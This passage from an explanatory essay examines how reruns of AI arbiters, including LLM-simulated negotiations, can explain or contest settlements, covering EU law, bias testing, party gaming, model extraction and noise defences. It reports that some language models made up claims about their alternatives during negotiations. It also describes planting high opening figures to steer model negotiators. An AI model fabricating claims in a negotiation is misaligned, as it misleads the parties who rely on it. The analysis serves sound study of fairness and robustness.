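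Changing the parties' names is worth testing because models react to who people are. In Christian and Mazor's experiment, both models systematically favoured some groups over others in otherwise identical cases. Telling the models to ignore race and gender only partly reduced this bias.

The evidence on whether speaking first helps is mixed. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), average prices were lower when the buyer made the first offer. Liang and Xu found hardly any difference, with buyers getting 54.1% of the gains when they opened and 52.8% when they didn't. In real bargaining, the first speaker may earn an advantage by preparing a good opening, but in a simulation the arbiter decides who opens, so any advantage from going first is unearned.

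Having the models switch sides can reveal much larger effects. When Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max negotiated in Liang and Xu's experiments, the buyer got 79% of the gains if Qwen was selling and 61% if Gemini was. Using the same model on both sides doesn't remove the problem, because a model may play one role better than the other. With Qwen3-Max on both sides, the buyer got 91% of the gains, compared with 38% on the same cases with GPT-5.2 on both sides.

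Suppose A receives 55 thousand on average when A's brief is in the first position and 49 thousand when it is in the second. The first position then gives A 3 thousand more than the average of the two. The operator can cancel this advantage by running half of the negotiations with A's brief in each position and averaging the results, which gives A 52 thousand. Speaking order and role need separate tests, since the effect of one may mask the effect of the other. Zhang and colleagues gave each model equal numbers of cases as buyer and seller, and as first and second speaker, and used the same underlying cases for every model.

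To pass a "no change" test, an arbiter should have a confidence interval for the shift that lies entirely within a tolerance the operator set in advance, say 3 thousand either side of zero. The lack of a statistically significant difference is not enough, because an operator could get that result by running very few negotiations. With the usual 98 runs on each side, an arbiter with no name effect would pass about 97% of the time.

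### When a rerun exposes a fault

Reruns are useful even when the simulation has these faults, because they can expose them. If A's priorities had no effect on the settlement and its model's opening number had a large one, that is the correct explanation of A's settlement, and A needs to hear it.

Someone reading the transcript could easily have missed this. The models in the car sale discussed each other's priorities accurately and at length, so anyone reading their reasoning would have assumed that those priorities shaped the price.

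The defence works only if the operator runs the right tests and acts on the results. A party that asks for one rerun about its staff hours and is told "no effect" can't tell whether the arbiter rejected the argument or never responds to arguments, so it also needs to see the results for the large changes. If the arbiter fails those tests, the operator should withdraw the settlement rather than explain it. It could then use a formula for the parts of the dispute that the parties can put into numbers.

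Fixes for failed negotiations also need to be tested for whether the outcome depends on the parties' inputs. Almost every negotiation failed without Andric's structured notes and reached agreement with them, but with Gemini, 42 of the 45 runs using the notes ended in a compromise. An arbiter that always compromises may ignore the parties' inputs as completely as one that never reaches a deal.

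## What a rerun is worth to a party contesting a settlement

A party contesting a settlement usually has to show that something went wrong and that correcting it would change the result. A rerun is good evidence for the second point but often provides little evidence for the first. EU law has begun to accept this kind of evidence, within limits that would exclude A and B today.

### What the EU's top court accepts

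The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February. An Austrian operator had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk using an automated check. When she asked how it had reached that result, the agency cited trade secrets. The little information it sent suggested that her credit was very good.

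The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court held that this is a genuine right to an explanation, and that its main purpose is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation has to describe the procedure actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data were used.

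The Court then came close to endorsing reruns. It said that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Because the national court decides whether that is enough, a counterfactual may satisfy the law in one case but not in another.

If A were a self-employed engineer, the bare bargaining formula would probably fail this test, but a statement such as "you would have received 60 if you had told the arbiter 30" might pass. But A and B are companies, and the right protects only individuals and their personal data. The judgment also concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. A draft award probably falls outside the rule if an arbitrator really reconsiders it, but might not if the arbitrator approves every draft unread.

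Explaining A's 55 also reveals something about B's walk-away value, which B may want to keep secret. When an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give the disputed material to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. The Court rejected that rule because a country can't decide the outcome of this weighing in advance.

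CK's case also shows why it is useful to rerun a calculation with the same inputs. The agency said it had given certain data about her equal weight, which led to a good score, but her actual profile had led to a refusal. The Court held that the agency had to explain any such difference. Before asking for any counterfactual, a party to a settlement can ask for the same check, to see whether the procedure the operator describes reproduces the award, allowing for random variation. If it doesn't, the operator has explained a different procedure from the one that produced the award.

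### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, and AI that does similar work in alternative dispute resolution. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system can qualify without recommending a decision, but tools for the parties and their lawyers fall outside this category.

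*We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) explains that the draft usually includes arbitration, because an award has legal effects, and usually excludes mediation, because its outcome isn't binding by itself. An arbiter that only suggests terms for A and B to sign would probably not be covered. If the arbiter's settlements were binding, a simulated negotiation that weighs B's claim about the late approval would arguably involve interpreting facts. The operator of a pure bargaining formula could reply that its system doesn't interpret anything or apply any law.

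Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system, must provide this explanation even if a human makes the final decision. The right could therefore cover awards that the GDPR rule misses. But a deployer might satisfy it with written reasons, so it doesn't clearly entitle anyone to a rerun.

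A party contesting a settlement now probably can't rely on Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left that article and the general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply to this list until 2 December 2027, and a right that depends on that classification is hard to enforce before then. Most systems already on the market by that date will also stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

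It is also unclear who would owe the explanation. The draft guidelines count arbitration institutions among the bodies that resolve disputes, although these institutions normally administer cases and leave the decision to arbitrators. In a joint letter, the SCC Arbitration Institute (2026) and other institutions asked the Commission to apply the high-risk label to the system that the arbitrators use to decide. If the Commission agrees, an arbitrator could owe A an explanation while the institution holds the software and records needed for a rerun. Ciarb's *We have signed a letter to the EU Commission about AI* (2026) expects the final guidelines at the end of 2026.

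### An error in the record

Reruns are most persuasive when the arbiter worked from a wrong input. Suppose A entered a walk-away value of 30 thousand, but the arbiter's summary recorded it as 20 thousand. A rerun with the correct figure gives A 60 thousand, which is 5 thousand more than the original settlement. The parties have no reason to argue about which change to test, because the arbiter should have had the correct figure to begin with.

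To prove that the record was wrong, A needs the form it submitted, not the rerun. An individual can have incorrect personal data corrected under the GDPR whether or not the error affected the decision. The rerun matters when that person wants the decision itself reopened.

A rerun can also show that an error was harmless. If the summary listed only half the hours A's staff had worked, correcting the figure would not change the settlement under the bargaining formula.

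A rerun has to correct all the proven errors together. Suppose the summary also recorded B's walk-away value as 10 when B had entered 20. Correcting both figures gives A 55 again, because the errors cancel out. A would benefit from reporting only the first error, so B needs a chance to add corrections before the rerun.

### A trait that should not have counted

A rerun can be more useful when a party suspects discrimination, because it tests the alleged wrong directly. US courts often ask whether a "similarly situated" person without the protected trait received better treatment, and they have struggled to say how similar that person must be. An AI arbiter can instead rerun the same file with only that trait changed. If A's average rises from 55 to 60 when only its owner's name changes, and repeated runs rule out chance, A has better evidence than any comparison with another company could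 provide.

Leben (2023) argues in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* that explanations are valuable to people mainly as evidence of whether a past decision was fair, and that counterfactuals provide two kinds of evidence. Positive evidence shows that changing something within the person's control would have led to a better result, while negative evidence shows that changing an irrelevant trait, such as gender, would not have. Positive evidence is stronger when the change would have been easier to make. A lender can defend a refusal more easily if paying off $2,000 of debt would have reversed it than if the applicant also needed a new career.

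Critics of tests that change a person's race object that race is not a single feature that can be switched while the rest of the person stays the same. Leben replies that such a test really changes the features that most closely predict race, and that finding no effect is still evidence that race played no significant part. This reply is weaker for a file full of prose, because changing the name leaves the address, schools and writing style as they were, and any of these may affect a language model's output. A rerun that finds an effect is therefore more informative than one that finds none.

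Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) raise a more serious problem in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Counterfactual explanations tend to name the features that are easiest to change, so they can hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race and leave people believing that the result was under their control. Even if the arbiter had taken 5 thousand from A because of the nationality of A's owner, it could truthfully tell A that a higher walk-away value would have brought more money. A party that suspects bias based on a trait has to ask for a test of that trait.

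Leben's theory also rests on the contestable premise that only features plausibly within people's control can justify treating them differently. Suppose B's lawsuit is worth little because B kept poor records. B could have kept better ones, so on this view a rerun with a stronger lawsuit is evidence of fairness. If it is worth little because B can't afford two years in court, the cause may be mostly bad luck. The formula makes the same deduction in both cases, and the rerun looks the same.

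### When nothing the party said would have helped

B wanted half the money, but its lawsuit was worth only 10, so no truthful statement from B would have produced an equal split. This doesn't make the settlement unfair, since A also has a claim on the money, and B could have strengthened its position earlier by keeping better records.

It would be more troubling if nothing B said could have changed the settlement. The GDPR gives individuals a right to express their point of view on certain automated decisions, and that right is worth little if nothing they say can affect the outcome. B could make a similar complaint about fairness even where the GDPR doesn't apply.

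But this is hard to prove with reruns. Anyone can see from a formula which inputs it ignores, but a simulated negotiation has an unlimited number of possible arguments, so an operator can report only that none of the statements it tested had an effect. If the arbiter also fails to respond to very large changes in the walk-away values, B has a much stronger complaint, because the fault no longer seems to lie in B's arguments.

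### Explaining a settlement and justifying it

An arbiter can respond sensibly to every input and still follow an unfair rule. Suppose it gives a bargaining weight of 0.8 to the company with the larger annual turnover, which is A. A receives 76 and B receives 24. If B's walk-away value rises by 10, B's share rises by 8. The change is smooth, goes in the expected direction and is the same every time. B might conclude from such reruns that the arbiter had treated it well.

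Only a rerun that swapped the two parties' turnovers would reveal the problem. A would then receive 34 thousand and B 66 thousand, so the rule costs B 42 thousand. The rerun measures that loss but can't show whether turnover should affect the settlement. A sharp change in the outcome after a small change in the inputs doesn't prove that a rule is unfair either, since even the ordinary Nash rule reassigned the whole test rig after a change of two priority points.

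Under US credit law, a rejected applicant receives a short list of principal reasons, usually no more than four, and the lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too long or too short. A counterfactual is more precise, such as "you would have been approved if you had earned $5,000 more". Barocas and colleagues see the list as closer to a justification, because it shows people what counted against them, and see the counterfactual as guidance for getting a different decision next time.

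Leben disagrees that people need to know how much each factor counted, arguing that counterfactuals are enough to judge fairness and that a company that has decided fairly doesn't owe anyone advice on how to do better. Leben is probably right that advice matters less to someone contesting a past result. But in the turnover example, counterfactuals would expose the rule only if somebody thought to vary turnover, while an honest list of the main factors would include turnover. A party should therefore ask for the rule and the main factors first, then use reruns to check them.

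A and B have less to argue about if they agreed on the rule beforehand. If they had chosen an equal split of the surplus, for example, an award of 76 to A instead of 55 would show that the operator hadn't applied that rule, and anyone with the inputs could confirm it.

### Why today's answer may fail on a later model

A party may also use an explanation to prepare for its next dispute. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders routinely retrain their models, for example after a recession or because borrowers changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. Advice that was correct when the lender gave it may therefore no longer work by the time a borrower has followed it.

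Suppose A learns that a walk-away value of 30 would have brought it 60, and spends a year improving its records. In its next dispute with B, A's lawsuit is now worth 30, B's is still worth 10, and there is again 100 to divide. This time a grant prevents A from receiving more than 60. The old arbiter, which used the Nash rule, would still have given A 60. But the operator has switched to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, under which A receives only 50. If the arbiter is a language model, an update could have a similar effect without anyone deciding to change the rule.

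Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has since changed. A lender can keep that promise with its own money, but an arbiter's operator would be promising B's money, since giving A the expected 60 would leave B with 40 instead of 50. The promise would be fair only if B had agreed to it or the operator paid the difference. In most cases, it would be better to date the explanation and state that it applies only to the version of the arbiter that produced the award.

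The advice can also mislead A even if the model doesn't change. The formula gives A more as A's walk-away value rises, but above 90 there is no deal. The answer also depends on which target result the operator chooses. A would have needed a walk-away value of 22 to receive 56, and 30 to receive 60. Barocas and colleagues describe the same difficulty with loans, where an applicant may learn how to qualify for a high interest rate but not for a low one.

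### What has to be in place before the dispute

A disputed rerun needs a record that neither side can alter. The operator should seal the record when it issues the award, before it knows who will complain. The record should contain the parties' documents, any summaries the AI wrote from them (which may have introduced errors), and any changes a human arbitrator made to the draft.

The model version also has to be identifiable and still available. An operator that rents its model can lose access when the provider withdraws that version. To avoid this, the operator could use a model it can store itself, or get the provider to keep the version available until the deadline for challenges has passed. If the version is gone, a rerun on its successor may show how such disputes are usually decided, but it's weak evidence of why A received this award, because an update can change the result.

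Someone also has to run the test. Barocas and colleagues suggest that institutions might owe a legal duty to explain decisions in the best interests of the person affected. This could work for a lender and a borrower, but an arbiter's operator serves two parties with opposing interests and has its own reputation to protect. A neutral expert would be a better choice. The expert could receive both sides' confidential figures, much as a court does under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, and report only what each party may know. Even the result alone can reveal information about the other side, so the expert would need rules about which questions to answer.

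The expert could also check whether the operator treated A like everyone else. In CK's case, a court-appointed expert proposed disclosing the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers. The EU Court didn't make this a general requirement, but a neutral expert could run a similar comparison without showing A other parties' files.

Finally, the parties need to agree in advance on what counts as a different result. Suppose they set the threshold at 2 thousand, and the expert runs the simulated negotiation 98 times with an error and 98 times without it. With a standard deviation of 5 thousand, the difference between the averages is known to within about 1.4 thousand either way. The same evidence can then lead to opposite outcomes, depending on who has to prove what:

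| Measured shift in A's favour | 95% interval | If A must prove a shift above 2 | If the operator must prove a shift below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.2 to 1.6 | Settlement stands | Settlement stands |
| 1 | −0.4 to 2.4 | Settlement stands | Settlement reopens |
| 3 | 1.6 to 4.4 | Settlement stands | Settlement reopens |
| 4 | 2.6 to 5.4 | Settlement reopens | Settlement reopens |

When the operator caused the error, there is a good case for making the operator prove that the effect was small, since it controls the system and can pay for more runs. When A only suspects that some input mattered, A should have to prove it. For a package, the parties also have to decide whether "different" refers to the terms or to their value, since the terms can change completely while their value barely changes.

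## Parties who use reruns to game the arbiter

A can also use the slope that explains its settlement to get a larger one. Each extra 1,000 in A's stated walk-away value adds 500 to A's share, even if the stated value is a misstatement (a false input that a party enters to get a better settlement).

### How far to exaggerate

Suppose A's lawsuit is worth 20 and B truthfully states 10:

| A's stated walk-away value | A receives | B receives |
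|---|---|---|
| 20 (true) | 55 | 45 |
| 30 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 75 | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 91 | no deal, so 20 from the lawsuit | no deal, so 10 from the lawsuit |

A can tell without a rerun that stating a higher figure would increase its settlement. But the highest figure that still produces a deal depends on B's figure, and if A guesses 91 it ends up in court. A few reruns would show A that it can safely go up to 90. If B is free to reject the settlement, A would stop a little lower, because B has no reason to accept 10 when its lawsuit is worth the same. Stating 85, for example, would give A 87.5 and leave B 12.5.

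B can exaggerate too. If each company overstates by 30, A still gets 55 and B 45, because only the gap between their figures affects the split. If each overstates by 40, there is no deal, and they lose the whole surplus of 70.

Reruns are even more useful for gaming a package. In the earlier division of the test rig and the computing cluster, an honest A puts 70 points on the rig and gets all of it. If A states 41 points instead, it still gets the rig and also gets 15% of the cluster, which raises the package's value under A's true priorities from 70 to almost 75. If it states 39, it loses the rig and gets 83% of the cluster, worth only 25. Without reruns, A would be reckless to state a number so close to the point where it loses the rig.

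In a simulated negotiation, a false walk-away value may matter less than a high opening figure, which A could plant in its brief. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* found that agreements between language models tend to follow the opening figure. The arbiter may also introduce false claims itself. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models made up claims about their alternatives to a deal, OpenAI's o4-mini most of all. The operator should therefore check whether a false claim came from A or from the model playing A before blaming A.

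### What A's award reveals about B

B may have given its walk-away value in confidence, but A can work it out from the award without a rerun. With an equal split, A's share is 50 plus half the gap between the two values. A received 55, so the gap is 10. A stated 20, so B must have stated 10.

If A doesn't know the bargaining weight, the award fits many combinations, such as a weight of 0.5 with B's value at 10, or a weight of 0.7 with B's value at 30. A can find the right combination with one rerun. When A states 30 instead of 20, its share rises by 5, so A keeps half of each extra thousand and its weight is 0.5. Since A's gain of 35 is half the surplus, the surplus is 70 and B's value is 10.

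Vaguer answers only slow A down. If the operator reveals only whether there would have been a deal, A can find B's value to the nearest thousand with seven answers, because each one halves the remaining range. A list of contributions can also reveal B's value. Suppose the explanation starts from 50,000 each and shows A that its own walk-away value added 10,000 to its share and B's subtracted 5,000. Each walk-away value changes the share by half its amount, so B stated 10,000.

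In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In some, the attacker obtains someone else's explanation and reconstructs that person's private inputs from it. For a linear formula with exact Shapley values, the reconstruction can be perfect. A competitor who got hold of A's explanation could therefore learn about both companies.

### Lying about preferences

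Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, examined what happens when parties misstate their attitude to risk. Because the Nash rule gives a cautious party less, each side in the division of a single good does best to claim as little caution as the rules permit, whatever the other claims. Suppose companies A and B are dividing 100, both walk-away values are zero, and each company is so cautious that it values a coin toss for 100 at only 25. If both admit this, each gets 50. If only A claims to be neutral about risk, A gets 67 and B gets 33. If both claim it, each gets 50 again.

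*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) extended this to several goods and to other rules, including Kalai-Smorodinsky. Each party reports its preferences, truthfully or not, and the rule treats the report as true. Sobel proved that some reasonable divisions are still possible when both parties misstate their preferences as cleverly as they can. These include any division that could result if the parties had equal budgets and bought shares of the goods at market prices, according to their true preferences.

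With equal budgets, A would buy the whole rig and B the whole cluster. The companies can reach the same division if both falsely state that they value each machine at 50 points. Many packages then tie under the Nash rule, and a tie-breaking rule can give A the rig and B the cluster. Neither company can do better by changing only its own statement. The settlement is sensible, but an explanation based on reruns would rest on priorities that neither company has.

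### What it costs to make honesty pay

An operator could try to design a rule under which each party does best by telling the truth. The revelation principle shows that this is always possible in a sense. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains how. The operator takes any bargaining procedure and works out how the parties would exaggerate in it. It then asks for their true values, applies those exaggerations itself and carries out the result. A party gains nothing by lying, because the arbiter already does whatever a profitable lie would have done.

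However, such a rule inherits the losses that exaggeration causes. Myerson and Satterthwaite considered a seller and a buyer who each know only what an object is worth to themselves. They proved that, in general, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- Honesty is each side's best policy if the other side is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- There is a deal whenever both could gain from one.
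- No outsider puts in money.

The proof assumes that every value within each range is possible and that the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's main example fits A and B closely. It includes a game in which the two sides name prices and split the difference, which is the same calculation as an equal split based on stated walk-away values. Suppose each company knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In the equilibrium, which comes from earlier work by Chatterjee and Samuelson, each company states 25 plus two thirds of its true value. A states 38.3, B states 31.7, and A receives 53.3. There is a deal only if the true values add up to 75 or less, so two companies with lawsuits worth 45 and 35 would go to court and lose the 20 they could have shared.

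On average, the companies keep 84% of the possible gains, and no other voluntary procedure without a subsidy does better in this example. To get a deal every time both could gain, with honest parties, an outsider would have to contribute at least 16.7 thousand per dispute, which equals the average gain from settling.

The honest version of this game gives A 50 plus *one third* of the gap between the true values, and allows no deal if those values add up to more than 75. A again receives 53.3. Overstating would raise A's share in any deal but make a deal less likely, and on average these effects make honesty the best choice.

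Honesty is worthwhile for A because A does not know what B stated. If the arbiter offers reruns before the inputs are final, A can use them to find out. Once A knows that B stated 10, it can state 65, just inside the limit, and receive 68.3 with no risk.

If B expects this, everyone except B may lose. Under the ordinary equal split, a company that can see B's figure will claim everything above it, so B's figure works like a final offer. B then does best by stating 55, halfway between its true 10 and 100, and the companies settle only if A's lawsuit is worth 45 or less. Over all possible values, the companies keep 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% without reruns. B's average gain rises from 7.0 to 8.3 thousand, while A's falls from 7.0 to 4.2 thousand.

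The impossibility result has exceptions. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade is possible if the parties are risk-averse enough, or if changes in wealth affect their choices strongly enough. That may help individuals with a lot at stake more than companies dividing a sum they can afford to lose. Even when a rule rewards honesty, parties may not be honest. In the experiments in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, people continued to shade their bids when bidding truthfully was their best choice whatever the other side did.

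### Learning the rule from its answers

Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification. If a bank bases loan approvals partly on how many credit cards an applicant holds, applicants may open or close cards to qualify. The designer has to choose a rule that still works after people change their data in response. *Strategic Classification* (2015) proves that, under some assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their data, finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, even for a designer who knows the correct decision for everyone.

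An operator who expected companies to overstate by 40 could deduct 40 from every stated value. This would rescue some deals, but it wouldn't protect an honest party. If A states its true value of 20 and B states 50 instead of 10, A gets 35 with or without the deduction, because the gap between the two values stays the same. Companies that learned about the deduction would also add another 40 to their figures.

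A party that doesn't know the rule can try to reconstruct it, which researchers call model extraction. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) studies yes-or-no rules that give each input a fixed weight and compare the total with a threshold. If a counterfactual shows the smallest change that flips the result, measured by straight-line distance, one exact counterfactual reveals the whole rule. The shortest path to the boundary between yes and no meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the change gives the weights and the end point gives the threshold.

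For A's target of 60, the smallest such change raises A's value from 20 to 25 and lowers B's from 10 to 5. The attacker can tell from the equal and opposite changes that the two values have equal and opposite weights, and from the end point that A's value must be at least 20 above B's. If distance is the sum of the changes instead, the attacker may need one more counterfactual than there are inputs, which is three here. This distance is therefore safer, and it also tends to give simpler explanations.

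More complicated rules can also leak. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents an attack that uses counterfactuals to copy decision trees. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study in which an attacker with 1,000 queries built a copy that agreed with the original on about 93% of cases in a census dataset. The copy improved when the attacker received several different counterfactuals per query. Showing a party several counterfactuals is also the usual protection against selective explanations, so that protection can make the rule easier to copy.

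Withholding explanations doesn't prevent someone from copying a model. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied models that classify rows of a table, using the models' predictions but no explanations. On data with continuous inputs, their copies agreed with the originals 7 percentage points more often than copies made by an earlier attack that had access to explanations. The attackers needed some realistic data, the model's probabilities and knowledge of the model's type.

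These targets are all much simpler than a 30-turn negotiation, but a party may not need to copy anything. If the arbiter runs on a commercial language model, the party can rent the same model, guess at the instructions and rehearse in private.

### Rehearsing before filing

The Resolution Simulator already lets some parties rehearse on a system closely related to the one that may decide their case. The American Arbitration Association suggests using it to develop legal or negotiation strategy. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), an article from a large law firm, recommends trial-running a party's "dispute packages" on the simulator. It also advises parties to write for AI readers, using clear headings, exhibits in a logical order and concise position statements.

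A party can honestly use reruns to rehearse its case. Lawyers have long practised their arguments on colleagues, and a clearer brief can lead to a more accurate decision. Rehearsal becomes dishonest when a party uses it to choose a false statement. Adding a summary to the timesheets because A found it makes them more persuasive is good advocacy, but if A finds that it would win had B approved the work a week later, changing the approval date is lying.

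Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose A discovers that its award rises when its exhibits appear in reverse order. Reversing them doesn't misrepresent the facts, but it exploits a fault that the operator should have caught in its own tests. Or suppose A leaves out an email because the simulator gave it a lot of weight against A. Every remaining document is genuine, but the omission misleads the arbiter and may also break the rules on disclosure.

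A rehearsal can mislead the party too, because A has to guess what B will submit and randomness in the arbiter's output makes some drafts look better than they are. To compare ten drafts properly, A could run each one 98 times, which would cost about $770 at the cached price for the negotiations described earlier. That is a small expense in a dispute over $100,000, so a well-funded party has good reason to do it.

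### Restricting reruns

The most obvious protection is to allow reruns only after both parties have finalized their inputs. A can still learn that stating 90 would have brought it 90, but can't use this in the same dispute. But a party also can't simply change an honest mistake that a rerun reveals, so it needs a separate way to submit corrections, backed by documents. Locking the inputs also doesn't keep B's value secret, because A can still work it out from the award.

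An operator can also limit the number of reruns. With a formula, even one rerun reveals an unknown weight, so any limit that allows an explanation also allows the leak. Attackers can also spread their questions over several identities, as Oksuz and colleagues note, and A might get a subsidiary to file a similar case. A limit has more effect on a simulated negotiation, where A needs about 200 runs to detect a shift of 2 thousand. But an honest party needs just as many to show that an error affected its award.

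A party can easily get around answers given in bands. Suppose the operator reports A's share only as "50 to 60" or "60 to 70". A can keep adjusting its stated value until the band changes, and a handful of reruns will show, as precisely as an exact answer would, that its share reaches 60 at a stated value of 30.

The operator could also recommend actions instead of reporting numbers. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) favours this approach because, in its model, the recommendations can't mislead the people who receive them. The arbiter might advise A to get its delivery notes signed on the next project, which would actually strengthen its case in any dispute over that project. But A couldn't use that advice to check whether its current award was correct.

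### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much an answer can reveal. Let D and D′ be two versions of the dispute that differ only in B's walk-away value. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1, no answer is more than about 1.1 times as likely under one version as under the other, so A learns very little about B. At ε = 1, an answer can be up to 2.7 times as likely. The budgets of separate answers add up, so the operator has to stop answering once it has spent the total.

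A common method adds random noise with a standard deviation of √2 × Δ / ε, where Δ is the most that the protected value can change the answer. Suppose the operator only wants to blur differences of up to 10 in B's value, such as whether it is 10 or 20. Such a difference changes A's share by 5, so Δ is 5. With a total budget of 1:

| Answers to A | Budget per answer | Standard deviation of the noise |
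|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 70.7 |

Protecting B's value over its whole range, from 0 to 80, would take eight times as much noise. Even a single answer would then have a standard deviation of 57 thousand, which would make it useless.

Without a budget, noise gives little protection. If the operator adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 7.1 thousand each time, A can ask the same question 50 times and average the answers to get within about 1 thousand of the true figure. Noise that looks substantial may also leave the information an attacker uses largely intact. In one test that Oksuz and colleagues cite, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of the stolen copies by less than 0.7 percentage points.

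Noise also hinders both honest and dishonest parties, because both want to know how much an input moves the settlement. Suppose the arbiter recorded A's walk-away value as 20 when A had entered 30. Correcting the error would raise A's share by 5 thousand, but with a single noisy answer at ε = 1, the rerun would show a *lower* share for A about 18% of the time. The noise hinders a dishonest A less, since it already knows that a higher figure would raise its share. It mainly makes it harder for A to find how high a figure it can enter before there is no deal.

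Adding noise to the reruns can't hide B's value if A knows the rule and receives an exact award. To hide it, the operator would have to add noise to the award itself, and the two companies would then gain or lose money by chance.

### Checking inputs, or doing without them

An operator could investigate some of the inputs and fine parties for false ones, but the fine would have to be large if checks were rare. A gains 35 thousand by stating 90 instead of 20. If the operator checks one dispute in ten, and A gets its honest 55 when caught, the fine has to be at least 315 thousand to remove the expected profit, which is more than three times the money in the account. If the operator checks half of all disputes, a fine of 35 thousand is enough, but the operator has to pay for five times as many checks.

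Penalties work best for facts that documents can prove, such as the date B approved the work, but a walk-away value is a forecast of what a court would award. If A's lawyers could honestly defend any figure from 10 to 40, A's share could be anywhere from 50 to 65 without a provable lie. A harsh penalty might also push honest parties to state less than they believe, for fear that their estimate will later look false.

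Another way is to leave the walk-away values out of the split, so that neither company has a figure to misstate. The arbiter announces a fixed division, such as 50 each, and each company accepts or rejects it. A and B would both accept, although A would get 5 less than under the equal split of the surplus. But if A's lawsuit were worth 60, A would refuse and the companies would lose a surplus of 30.

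*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. For A and B, this condition means that the median walk-away values for such companies add up to less than 100. If every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely, an even division keeps 75% of the gains, compared with 84% for the split-the-difference game without reruns.

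### Reruns by a neutral body

A neutral expert who runs the tests for a contested settlement could also guard against gaming. The expert would refuse questions such as "how high could I have gone?" but would check whether an error in the record had affected the award.

The wording of the answer still affects how much a party learns. Suppose A doesn't know its bargaining weight and asks whether correcting its value from 20 to 30 would have changed its share. If the expert answers that the share would have changed by exactly 5, A can work out the weight, and so B's value. If the expert only confirms that the change is above an agreed threshold of 2, A learns that its weight is below 0.8 and can work out from its award that B's value is between 0 and 36. A already knew the value was below 45, so it learns much less than from the exact answer.

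This protection costs money, and both parties have to trust the expert. A party that receives only a "yes" can't check the calculation. The expert also needs a record of earlier questions, because a series of individually harmless answers can reveal as much as one exact answer.

### Parties who come back, and parties with a copy

Locking the inputs doesn't stop a party from using what a rerun reveals in a later dispute. A and B may have another dispute next year, or A's lawyers may represent fifty companies like A. The lawyers can use a rerun from one case to prepare the next client's inputs, even if that client has never used the arbiter. They won't know the new opponent's walk-away value, but they will know the rule and may have seen what similar opponents stated.

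The operator might respond by changing the rule often and keeping the current version secret. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies this for yes-or-no decisions about a stream of applicants. Applicants who can't see the current rule respond to an average of past rules, weighted toward recent ones. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes many times more mistakes than if it had published the rule. The increase includes a factor of 1 / (1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old rules, so a γ of 0.9 can mean ten times as many mistakes.

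Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra error from secrecy the "price of opacity". It can be large even when people have a fairly accurate idea of the rule. People who change their data tend to stop just past the line they need to cross, where a small mistake about its position changes the result. A would have the same problem with a copy of the arbiter that put the limit at 92 instead of 90. If A relied on the copy and stated 92, A would go to court and get 20. The price can also be negative, in which case secrecy helps the decision-maker.

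Keeping a formula secret favours whoever can build the best copy of it. Ghalme and colleagues cite SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scoring formula is secret, and describe how volunteers collected people's data to reconstruct it. In the researchers' experiments with loan data, secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer other people's results to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) cites similar work in which groups with unequal access to past decisions got unfair outcomes.

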